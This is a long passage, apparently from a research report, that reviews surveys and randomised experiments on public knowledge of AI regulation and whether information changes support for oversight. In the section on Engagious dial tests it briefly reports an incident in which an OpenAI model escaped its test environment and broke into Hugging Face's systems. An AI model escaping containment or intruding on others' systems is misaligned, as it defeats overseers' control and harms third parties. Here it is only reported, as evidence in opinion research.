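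The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked whether existing laws and safeguards for AI were adequate. Averaged across four questions, 43 per cent said they were, 38 per cent said they were not and 19 per cent were neutral. Only 17 per cent were aware of any rules, so at least 64 per cent of the sample judged rules they did not know of. In the Czech Republic the figure was at least 70 per cent. Some of these answers are still meaningful, because one question asked whether there were enough safeguards for the respondent to feel comfortable, which people can answer without knowing any law. But people who call the current rules inadequate are mostly expressing unease.

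No survey seems to have asked whether people wrongly believe that AI models must already pass a government safety test. This is a serious gap, because the belief would change what the support figures mean. An American who assumes that AI goes through something like drug approval may tell a pollster that tests should be compulsory without wanting anything new. Indirect evidence suggests that the belief is not widespread, since only 29 per cent of Americans in the Melbourne study thought existing rules and safeguards adequate. But someone can believe that tests exist and also think them too weak. A true-or-false question would measure how common the belief is. It would also show whether accurate information is likely to raise or lower support, since people who learn that a safeguard they had counted on doesn't exist have a new reason to demand it.

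### Who says "not sure"

Another way to gauge how much people know is to count how many decline to answer. Few do on general questions. In a Gallup poll that asked people to choose between rules for AI safety and developing AI as fast as possible, 11 per cent were unsure. The share tends to rise when a question names particular actors.

| Question | Pollster | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Has government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1% |
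| Keep safety rules, or develop AI as fast as possible? | Gallup | 11% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation? | AI Policy Institute | 14% |
| Support or oppose the government's existing testing with AI companies? | AI Policy Institute | 18% |
| Should the federal government or the states lead on regulation? | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 33% |
| Who should have the final say on safety, government or the companies? | Verasight | 35% |
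| Whom do you trust more in a live dispute, the US government or Anthropic? | Verasight | 56% |

Comparisons between pollsters are risky because each handles "not sure" differently. In Verasight's poll, 56 per cent chose an unusually inviting option, that they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Comparing the two Annenberg rows is safer, since the same 1,330 people answered both questions in the same survey in early 2026. Hardly anyone was unsure whether government had done enough, but a third were unsure which government should act. The share unsure which government should act was 42 per cent among people who had not used AI in the past month and 28 per cent among heavy users.

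Even this comparison exaggerates somewhat. People with no opinion on the amount of regulation could choose "about the right amount", but the question about who should lead had no middle option, so some of the 33 per cent may have wanted both levels of government involved. People were also unsure about matters unrelated to institutions. In the same survey, 30 per cent could not say how AI would affect competition with China, compared with 10 per cent for medical research. People answer "not sure" more often when a question feels hard, and questions about who should run oversight evidently do.

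A small share of "don't know" answers is not evidence that people know about a subject. When Forsa asked Germans in 2023 whether the EU's AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough, only 8 per cent answered "don't know", although 77 per cent had never heard of the rules. At least 69 per cent therefore judged rules they had never heard of. If the interviewers described the rules first, these people were reacting to the description. A large share of "don't know" answers is better evidence that people lack knowledge, because few people who have an opinion decline to give it.

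### Whether the better informed are more supportive

Evidence is mixed on whether people more familiar with AI are more likely to support regulating it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. People who knew more about AI agreed more strongly, even among those of similar age, education, income, trust in government and perception of the risks. In the Annenberg panel's summer survey, however, 63 per cent of heavy AI users said government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70 per cent of light users and 71 per cent of non-users.

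The conflict is smaller than it looks. With 483 heavy users and 253 non-users, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points after allowing for the survey's weighting. Use is also not the same as knowledge. The questions differ too, since a person can agree that AI requires regulation and think that it already has enough. Among heavy users, 29 per cent chose "about the right amount", compared with 15 per cent of non-users.

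Heavy users were also the least likely to say that government had done too much, at 6 per cent against 13 per cent of non-users. The ratio of "too little" to "too much" answers was about ten to one among heavy users and between five and six to one among non-users. The spring survey shows the same pattern. People who are more familiar with AI seem more content with the present amount of regulation, but not hostile to regulation.

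Cremaschi and colleagues instead fitted a Bayesian network to the German data. In this kind of diagram, each survey answer is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the second answer depends on the first. Each point has a table of probabilities, such as the chance that someone supports legal requirements for AI given their voting intention and their view of the EU's rules. A program searched for the diagram that best fitted the answers without needless arrows, and repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to see which arrows appeared consistently. The researchers ruled out some arrows in advance, such as those from opinions about AI to a person's age.

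In the resulting network, having heard of the EU's rules accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the variation in support for legal requirements, and feeling well informed for 0.5 per cent. A person's view of the EU's rules accounted for 33 per cent, voting intention for 13 per cent and recent media exposure to AI for 12 per cent. Among people who thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, 93 per cent wanted legal requirements, compared with 73 per cent of those who thought the rules were too strict.

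The larger percentages seem inflated. The paper defines each one as the variance of average support between groups divided by the total variance of support. That formula gives about 4.5 per cent for people's view of the EU's rules when applied to the paper's own probabilities, and the figure for media exposure shrinks in proportion. The ranking stays the same, with awareness last. About 90 per cent of Germans wanted legal requirements, so there was little variation to explain.

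Interest in AI did separate people who had heard of the EU's rules from people who hadn't, with estimated awareness of 7 per cent among Germans with no interest in AI and 40 per cent among the very interested. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that people with AI training or greater AI literacy were more aware of the laws (correlations of 0.34 to 0.42) and inferred that literacy programmes could raise awareness. Perhaps they could, but the German figures make this recommendation look hasty. People who are curious about AI both sign up for courses and read about legislation, so a course might do much less for people who aren't curious.

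Differences in opinion between AI users and non-users may also come from age, sex, education or wealth. In DSIT's survey, 75 per cent of people with a degree had used generative AI in the past three months, compared with 19 per cent of those with no qualifications. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action* describes polling in which regular users were more likely to trust AI, and were also more likely to be younger, male and better off.

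People's opinions of AI can also affect whether they use it. Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* reports that more than half of British people with no experience of AI regarded it as a risk, compared with a quarter of regular users. Many non-users had evidently made up their minds before trying AI, so this gap does not show that using it calms people down. When DSIT asked non-users why they stayed away, 44 per cent said they preferred to do things without AI, 33 per cent worried about privacy or security and 31 per cent worried that it might be inaccurate. Alarm may instead increase knowledge, if people who are alarmed by AI read more about it. That alone could produce Lundgren and Tallberg's result, even if nobody changed their view because of something they learned.

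Studies of related attitudes have not found a consistent pattern either. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), neither self-rated knowledge of AI nor personal use of it predicted how much risk people would accept from AI in the legal system. Some of the earlier studies the paper reviews found a link, while others did not.

A correlation can also hide an effect. In the Annenberg panel, 9 per cent of non-users expected AI's impact on the country to be positive, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users, and Elsey and Moss found that optimists were more inclined to oppose a new agency. If learning about AI's failures makes people want more oversight and enjoying AI makes them want less, heavy users, who do plenty of both, could support oversight about as much as everyone else even if each influence were strong. Reading one paragraph about what a testing institute can and can't do would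 inform people without making them enjoy AI more, so its effect could be very different from the gap between users and non-users.

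## What experiments with information about AI have found

Experiments with random assignment avoid the problems of comparing AI users with non-users, and they suggest that reading a few hundred words can change how dangerous people think AI is. Changes in support for regulation have been smaller, and several of the experiments had too few participants to detect changes of a realistic size.

### How many people an experiment needs

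Suppose 60 per cent of people support a new AI regulator, and reading an explainer would raise that to 63 per cent. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the experiment's power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of announcing an effect when there is none (the significance level). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the levels of support without and with the explainer, each group then needs about

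*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 60 to 63 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.473 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,100.

| Support without the explainer | Support with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 37,500 |
| 60% | 62% | 9,300 |
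| 60% | 63% | 4,100 |
| 60% | 65% | 1,500 |
| 60% | 70% | 350 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Answers on a seven-point scale carry more information than yes-or-no answers, so experiments that use such scales can use somewhat fewer people.

An experiment that is too small also misleads when it finds a significant effect. With 500 people per group, researchers would detect a true 3-point rise only about one time in six. To count as significant, their estimate would have to be at least 6 points, twice the true rise. If journals and campaigners mostly publicise significant results, small experiments will make explanations look more effective than they are.

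### Articles about benefits and risks

In May 2024 a team of American researchers tested mock news articles about AI on members of an online panel, chosen to match the census on age, sex, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group of 1,330 people then answered the questions without reading an article. Another 829 first read a 426-word article about how AI would bring better health care, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching, while 877 read a 405-word article about what could go wrong in the same areas. Everyone answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

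| Question | Change after the benefits article | Change after the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life be positive? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is it for the federal government to regulate AI? | No significant change | +0.21 |
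| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

(The researchers give identical figures for the second and third questions, which may be coincidence or a copying slip.)

The most important result here is the rise of 0.21 in the importance of regulation, which is about 0.12 standard deviations, calculated from the published p-value and the group sizes. On a yes-or-no question with 60 per cent support, that would be a gain of 5 or 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 10 points.

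Even that figure may be too high. The survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, but the control group had no article to read. If the researchers meant the three groups to be the same size, they lost a third or more of the people assigned to read an article. Those who stayed were probably more patient and more interested in the subject, and may already have cared more about regulation. That would exaggerate the effect of the risks article and hide any fall in support among readers of the benefits article, which fits the pattern in the table. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a less strict rule for its surveys of 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023, which required people to keep the message on screen for at least 30 seconds.

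The benefits article may also have reduced support for regulation by an amount too small to detect. With groups of this size, the researchers would have missed a fall of 0.15 points more than half the time. A separate experiment on AI's environmental effects found that optimistic material lowered support for regulation.

Shorter texts seem to have less effect. In the earlier experiment *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people read a single sentence presenting AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent after the hopeful sentence, 55 per cent after the gloomy one, and 58 per cent among people who read neither. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film robots made no difference.

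### Headlines about extinction

Critics worry that warnings of extinction from AI distract the public from harm it already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines about one topic: AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

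The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance even if all were false. The last column shows the adjusted p-values.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
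| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

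The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 6 or 7 per cent of its length. On the ten-point scale, the rise was only about 3 per cent of the length, and after the adjustment it could be due to chance. The effect is probably real but modest, and its size depends on how researchers measure it.

The experiments found little sign that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which is the best evidence for the critics, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce this result. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than catastrophe. The headlines about extinction also made readers take the danger more seriously, whereas Trippenbach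 and colleagues thought such warnings would lead people to dismiss it. Nobody surveyed the participants again, so the effect could have faded within days.

The first two experiments also measured support for a petition on responsible AI development, and the second measured support for AI governance. The article's main text covers only beliefs about harm, so it adds little on whether alarm about AI increases support for oversight.

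### Dates for losing a job

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang directly tested whether alarm about AI affects people's policy views (their abstract appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read about experts' predictions that AI could replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses. One group read that this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060.

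Together, the three texts made people more concerned about losing jobs to technology, but they did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining. A nearer date did not generally cause more alarm than a distant one. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, and that the researchers suspect people found that date more believable.

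Menon and Zhang conclude that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn", but their sample is too small to fully support that conclusion for policy. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. The risks article raised support for regulation by 0.12 standard deviations. If the texts had raised support for these policies by as much, the researchers would have missed the effect about three times in ten when combining the three texts, and about half the time for any single date. Their result does rule out a large shift, such as 15 points, with some confidence.

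The policies also differ from oversight. A person who has just read that AI will replace nurses may worry more and still dislike a basic income because of its cost. That reaction is weak evidence of whether they would want someone to test AI models before release.

Officials may be no easier to persuade than voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) includes an experiment in which some officials, chosen at random, read a prompt about AI's long-term effects before judging whether AI would be good or bad for the country up to 2100. The prompt had no statistically significant effect on their answers.

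### Deliberation with a comparison group

A deliberative poll gives people more information than a few paragraphs can. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give its members balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The better-designed polls also survey a control group twice, without deliberation in between. If support rises from 60 to 70 per cent among participants and from 60 to 64 per cent in the control group, the estimated effect of deliberating is 6 percentage points, a calculation known as a difference in differences.

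Comparing participants with a control group guards against news events that shift everyone's opinions, but not against every difference between the groups. People who agree to spend hours discussing AI may be more open to changing their minds than people who only fill in a form. For this reason, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) compared the two groups' demographic traits and opinions before deliberation in its report on a forum about AI chatbots, run for Meta in October 2023. The forum involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes another forum, with about 900 participants and about 1,000 controls in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Both forums focused more on how AI should behave than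 on who should supervise it.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports on the poll most closely related to oversight, held in October 2025. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the Colorado Consumer AI Act, a state law on software that makes decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. Comparing yes-or-no answers between groups this small can reliably detect only very large effects, of at least about 13 percentage points nationally and 25 in Colorado. Deliberation may well have effects that large on some questions, but smaller effects would probably go undetected.

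Deliberation can also raise support for AI itself. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues ran a deliberative poll with a control group. After learning about concrete uses, participants were more supportive of using AI to help make decisions, according to the abstract on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page.

Another forum suggests that greater warmth towards AI need not weaken support for safeguards. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* covers discussions among 503 people in the United States and India in November 2025 about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Participants were cautious about medical and financial uses, but open to them if there were safeguards such as asking the user's approval before completing an action. The lab's account mentions no control group, so the results show what participants thought after discussion, but not whether discussion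 changed their views.

### Comparing messages with one another

Campaigners often want to know which of several messages works best, and they do not need a control group to find out. Trippenbach and colleagues found that jobs and children were the strongest themes and extinction the weakest, using a technique called maximum difference scaling. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four and picked the best and worst message in each, seeing each message about three times on average. A message scores zero if people choose it as best and as worst equally often.

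This method makes people distinguish between messages, whereas a rating scale would let them call every message compelling. But one badly written message can lower a whole theme's score. Mental health did poorly largely because of a single message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme scored about zero. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

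The two best themes may not produce political pressure. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This fits Menon and Zhang's randomized experiment, in which warnings about jobs raised worry but had no detectable effect on policy views. A campaign that chose its theme by message score alone could make people anxious without leading them to ask the government for anything.

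Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a different method, the dial test, in which focus group members turn a dial as they listen to a script so researchers can see which lines please or annoy them. Engagious ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, in two rounds.

In the first round, in late July, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. By the second round, in August, more had emerged about the incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it. Many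 were horrified, and the claims about future dangers no longer seemed to them like fearmongering.

Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figures for it. The rounds also differed in other ways. The groups met weeks apart, and the second script included an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction and replaced the argument that AI makes people stupid with the more popular one that it is dehumanising. The incident is the most plausible reason for the change, because it answered the conservatives' objection that the danger was conjecture, but confirming this would require a randomised comparison of the two scripts.

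### Before and after, without a control group

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could end humanity. On 11 March 2026 he spoke at Harvard University for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience questioned him for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

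Among 89 respondents, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The question assumed that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. The median overstates the change because respondents chose from seven bands, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its band, so the median could move only in steps. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and did not change for 54.

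The people who knew least moved most:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The deficit model predicts that gradient, but there are other possible explanations. Newcomers may be more willing to agree with a speaker they have just heard. The survey also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when confident listeners might overestimate how much they had known before. The fall among experts comes from two people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives some evidence that specialists are hard to persuade. AI experts who read articles about safety became slightly more concerned, but the change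 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to attend a talk with such a title are not typical, and that some may have felt pressure to raise their estimates. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey, 40 did not provide a matching second one. If listeners who disliked the argument were more likely to leave early, the average rise among those who stayed is larger than it would have been for the whole audience. The survey also had no questions about regulation.

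The FrameWorks Institute studied people's knowledge of AI instead of their worry about it. It asked 250 people nine questions about AI, showed each of them one of five one-sentence definitions, and repeated the questions. Their answers improved, and 21 per cent said their understanding of AI had changed. Everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice, but the result is still an encouraging sign that one sentence can teach people something.

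Wilson's trial, in which 81 per cent of readers said a short text had made them more favourable to federal regulation, is weaker evidence still, because it relied on people's own accounts of how their views had changed. In randomised experiments, a one-sided article raised support by roughly 5 or 6 points. The texts and samples differ, but most of the gap probably comes from asking people whether they had changed their views. Someone who already favoured regulation can find an article persuasive and report having become "more supportive", even if they would have given the same answer about regulation without reading it.

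The comparison between Wilson's four texts is sounder because he assigned them at random. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, ahead of an account of experts' concerns, an argument that AI pursues goals too literally, and an analogy in which an eight-year-old must judge adults. But only 25 people read each text, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, several times larger than the effects in the big experiments.

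### Opinion after a balanced briefing

Respondents to the University of Maryland's 2025 public consultation survey read a briefing and arguments that experts from each side of the debate had reviewed. Afterwards, 79 per cent favoured making certain AI programs pass a government test before use, 78 per cent favoured government audits with power to require fixes, and 74 per cent favoured making companies disclose how they trained the programs (Program for Public Consultation, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

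The survey did not find the counterargument that sceptics expect to destroy majority support. Most respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, but about four in five still favoured testing. Support had also changed little since March 2024, more than a year earlier, when 81 per cent favoured the tests and 77 per cent the audits. In the same surveys, support for a treaty banning autonomous weapons fell from 81 to 74 per cent, so they could detect changes in opinion.

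The survey had no unbriefed group, so it can't show how much the briefing changed anyone's view, though the organisers could have found out cheaply by asking a random half of the sample for its view beforehand. The briefing's starting point was also not wholly neutral. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says the survey compared preventive regulation to government-required tests of new drugs, a comparison that regulators like. The proposals covered programs that make important decisions about people in areas such as banking, health care and employment, so they are only indirect evidence about support for testing general-purpose models for hacking or loss of control. The sample also came from opt-in panels, with a response rate of 7.9 per cent.

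### How long the effects last

The experiments with articles, headlines and job predictions measured opinion in a single sitting. Research on political persuasion suggests that much of the effect they found would soon disappear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing a political issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

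*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that persuasive effects mostly faded over time. Conversations with an AI initially moved opinion by 12.9 points, and conversations with expert human persuaders moved it by 7.3. When researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the humans' to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

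Neither study concerned AI oversight, and reading an article is less absorbing than a conversation, so the effect of an article could fade faster or more slowly than in those studies. As a rough guide, if the risks article raised support for regulation by 5.6 points and 36 to 42 per cent of that gain lasted, a little over 2 points would remain. If only a seventh lasted, as in the AI conversations, less than 1 point would remain. Detecting the smaller gain would require more than 37,000 people in each group to return for the second survey.

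Information may still have a lasting effect. An experiment in which people read an explanation once can't measure the effect of a campaign that repeats its message for months, or of news of a serious accident, which may reach people through many sources in a week. Testing Bauer and colleagues' idea that information makes attitudes firmer would also take at least two interviews after the explanation, and a comparison group that didn't receive it.

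### Little room to rise

At the Harvard talk, 93 per cent of respondents agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96 per cent agreed afterwards. There was little room for a larger gain because only about six of the 89 people had not already agreed, which is known as a ceiling effect. The share who *strongly* agreed had more room to grow, and it rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

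Support for AI oversight is often so high in polls that information has little room to raise it. Between 82 and 86 per cent of likely voters endorsed the AI Policy Institute's three statements about keeping AI under human control. If an explainer persuades one in five of the people who don't already agree, it raises support by 8 points on a question that starts at 60 per cent, and researchers need about 560 people per group to detect that. On a question that starts at 86 per cent, it raises support by less than 3 points, and they need about 2,200 people per group.

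An experimenter testing whether information affects opinion should therefore avoid the most popular statements. The institute's question about the government's existing testing with AI companies would be a better choice, because 59 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were unsure. An explainer could also describe that testing. Questions that offer a real alternative, or ask how strongly people hold a view, would leave more room for change in either direction.

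### From concern to policy

Information changes people's concern about AI more easily than their policy views, even in the same people. An article about AI's risks lowered readers' expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only about a quarter as much. Warnings about AI's effect on jobs raised concern but had no detectable effect on support for three remedies.

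Some of this may be a ceiling effect. Another likely reason is that support for oversight does not depend much on fear of catastrophe. In Engagious' first round, participants supported six policies, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If a parent already wants companies to report accidents because he distrusts them with his children's data, persuading him that AI might escape human control gives him another reason to hold the same view.

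People who worry about AI may also withhold support for oversight because they doubt government. Conservatives in the focus groups accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Liberals liked the measures too, but some expected companies to flout the rules or officials to enforce them badly. The experiments mostly gave people information about AI's dangers, which doesn't address these doubts, and none tested a description of what an AI safety institute does.

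Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, on issues such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. How much people learned was strongly associated with changes in their opinions and only weakly, if at all, with whether they signed. An explainer on AI oversight could therefore teach its readers a good deal and persuade some of them to support it, without getting them to write to a legislator.

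## Whether it matters who does the explaining

In most of the experiments with articles and headlines, the researchers wrote or adapted the texts and gave readers little reason to trust or distrust the author. Outside an experiment, people usually learn about AI oversight from someone with a stake in it, such as a company describing how carefully it tests its models, a government institute describing its own work, or a university scientist describing the danger she studies for a living. Whether the same paragraph persuades readers might depend on which of these sources it comes from.

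### Warnings and reassurances from AI companies

A company that warns about its own product seems to speak against its commercial interest, which gives listeners some reason to believe it. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that the public believed such warnings. If so, a developer's warning should raise support for oversight more than the same warning from a campaign group.

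Others doubt that such warnings hurt the companies. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* contrasted the 2023 statement with critics' complaints about harm that AI already does, such as exploiting workers and using up resources. Critics also accuse companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't meet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the charge that safety messaging promotes regulation favourable to Anthropic, and Anthropic's reply that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, itself included. The accusers have interests too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology, has launched his own political fundraising committee.

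There is little evidence on developers' warnings, and it is mixed. In Engagious' focus groups, liberals found executives' warnings fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Trippenbach and colleagues see no strong evidence that warnings from authority figures have made the public more interested in regulating AI.

When a company talks about its precautions, people may believe it and see less need for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this by telling voters, activists and government officials about voluntary programmes in which firms limited their own environmental damage. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Malhotra, in Stanford GSB (2019), describes the firms' message as a signal that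 they are solving the problem and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

The White House accord of September 2026 resembles such a programme, since most of the leading American developers signed it. Majorities of voters in both parties still wanted stricter regulation in the days afterwards, but those majorities might have been larger without the accord. The finding also matters for the government institutes. An explainer about companies letting an institute test their models describes voluntary cooperation by most of an industry, so it could lower demand for compulsory testing even if the institute wrote it to win support. An announcement can also raise demand for regulation, by alerting people to a problem they had not thought about.

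Promises about AI's benefits may not reassure many people. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Amodei says most people find the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive and that a glossy marketing campaign won't win back their trust. Engagious' participants reacted similarly to a script against regulation. They did not believe many of its claims about longer lives, more food and a stronger economy.

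### Scientists and journalists

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran the most relevant experiment on messengers in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, although their texts were about energy use rather than safety. They recruited Americans through Prolific and kept 2,142 after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check. One fifth read nothing about AI's environmental effects, and the rest read one of two short texts, each of which had two versions.

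The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by 40 per cent if combined with energy policies and low-carbon electricity. The negative text said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text had two versions with nearly identical wording, except that in one the information came from a scientific study or a scientist, and in the other from a news article.

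The texts changed what people believed about AI and the environment. On a scale from −100 (AI will affect the environment negatively) to +100 (positively), the control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. The source made almost no difference to these beliefs. The negative text lowered them by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and by 30.4 when it cited the news.

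Participants also rated, on a scale of the same length, whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation. The control group averaged 41.7, and the texts changed the average much less. Two of the entries below are calculated from the others, assuming the groups were of equal size.

| Text | Scientific source | News source | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | +7.6 | about +3.3 | +5.4 |
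| Positive | about −2.5 | −6.0 | −4.2 |

The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation as an effect of the positive text, but the 4.2-point fall could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues registered their predicted direction for each effect in advance, so they used one-sided tests, which count only results in that direction. These gave p-values of 0.069 for the positive text and 0.027 for the negative one. The more usual two-sided tests would double both, and neither effect would be significant at the 5 per cent level.

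Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the messenger had little impact. This is clearly right for beliefs about the environment, but their experiment was too small to show whether it also holds for regulation. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about 6.4 points for the difference between two versions of the same text, which is larger than the effect of the negative text. A scientist could have been twice as persuasive as a journalist and the experiment would probably not have detected it. Detecting a difference half the size of the negative text's effect would have taken nearly 5,000 people in each group instead of about 430.

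In the table, both texts left readers about 4 points more favourable to regulation when the source was scientific. Mentioning science might have a real effect, but the margin of error on the average difference is about 4.5 points. The only significant difference between messengers was that the positive text increased interest in an AI-enabled refrigerator by 9 points more when it cited a scientific study. With two texts and a dozen or so outcomes, chance alone would produce about one such result.

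Neither messenger had an obvious interest in the answer, and both were passing on scientific research, so readers had little reason to treat them differently. An experiment on home heating that Brodeur and colleagues cite also found that the content of the message mattered but which of four messengers delivered it did not. A developer writing about its own regulator is a much harder test. Brodeur and colleagues recommend that future work compare trust in technology companies with trust in governments.

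In the same study, the positive text, which described AI-controlled heating and cooling, raised support for subsidising it by 15 points, nearly three times as much as the negative text raised support for regulation. A text probably affects opinion most on the policy it describes, whoever signs it, so a paragraph about an AI safety institute may raise support for the institute more than a general article about AI's dangers would. Readers of all four versions also rated themselves slightly less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, perhaps because reading the text made them realise how much they didn't know.

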